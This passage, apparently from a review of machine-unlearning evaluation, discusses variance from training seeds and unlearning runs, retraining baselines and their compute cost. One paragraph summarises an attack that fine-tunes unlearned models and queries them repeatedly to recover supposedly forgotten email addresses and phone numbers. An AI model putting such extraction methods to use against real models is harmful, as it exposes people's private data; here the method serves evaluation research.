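The models to be unlearned also vary. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers from 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. With I trained models and J unlearning runs per model, the variance of the average result is

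(1/I) · [σ²(training) + σ²(unlearning)/J]

With one unlearning method, accuracy on the forgotten images had an average variance of 38.6 squared percentage points from training and 22.9 from unlearning. Ten unlearning runs on one trained model give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run on each of ten trained models gives 2.5. Accuracy usually varied less among retrained models, so comparing average accuracy may require fewer retrained models than original ones.

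A behavioural test should also include attempts to bring the knowledge back. Boglioni and colleagues trained their unlearned models on other people's profiles, then asked up to 200 times for details from each supposedly forgotten profile. This recovered many email addresses from models unlearned with the two methods that try to locate knowledge before removing it. The method with the correct locations leaked the fewest, although the best ordinary method was equally resistant for numerical details such as phone numbers. Running the same attack on retrained models would show how many addresses a model can guess from a name.

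The main drawback is the computation required. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to fine-tune a language model with one billion weights on a small set of invented facts, so repeating this 20 times is easy. Pretraining 20 of Speck and Shepard's much smaller models would take 196 hours. For a large commercial model, even one full retraining is usually too expensive.

If the documents appeared late in training, researchers can avoid most of this computation by retraining from the last checkpoint before them. The retrained models share all training up to that checkpoint, so they vary less than models retrained from scratch. They are a suitable baseline for judging whether this particular model has forgotten the documents, but they may underestimate how much fully retrained models would differ.
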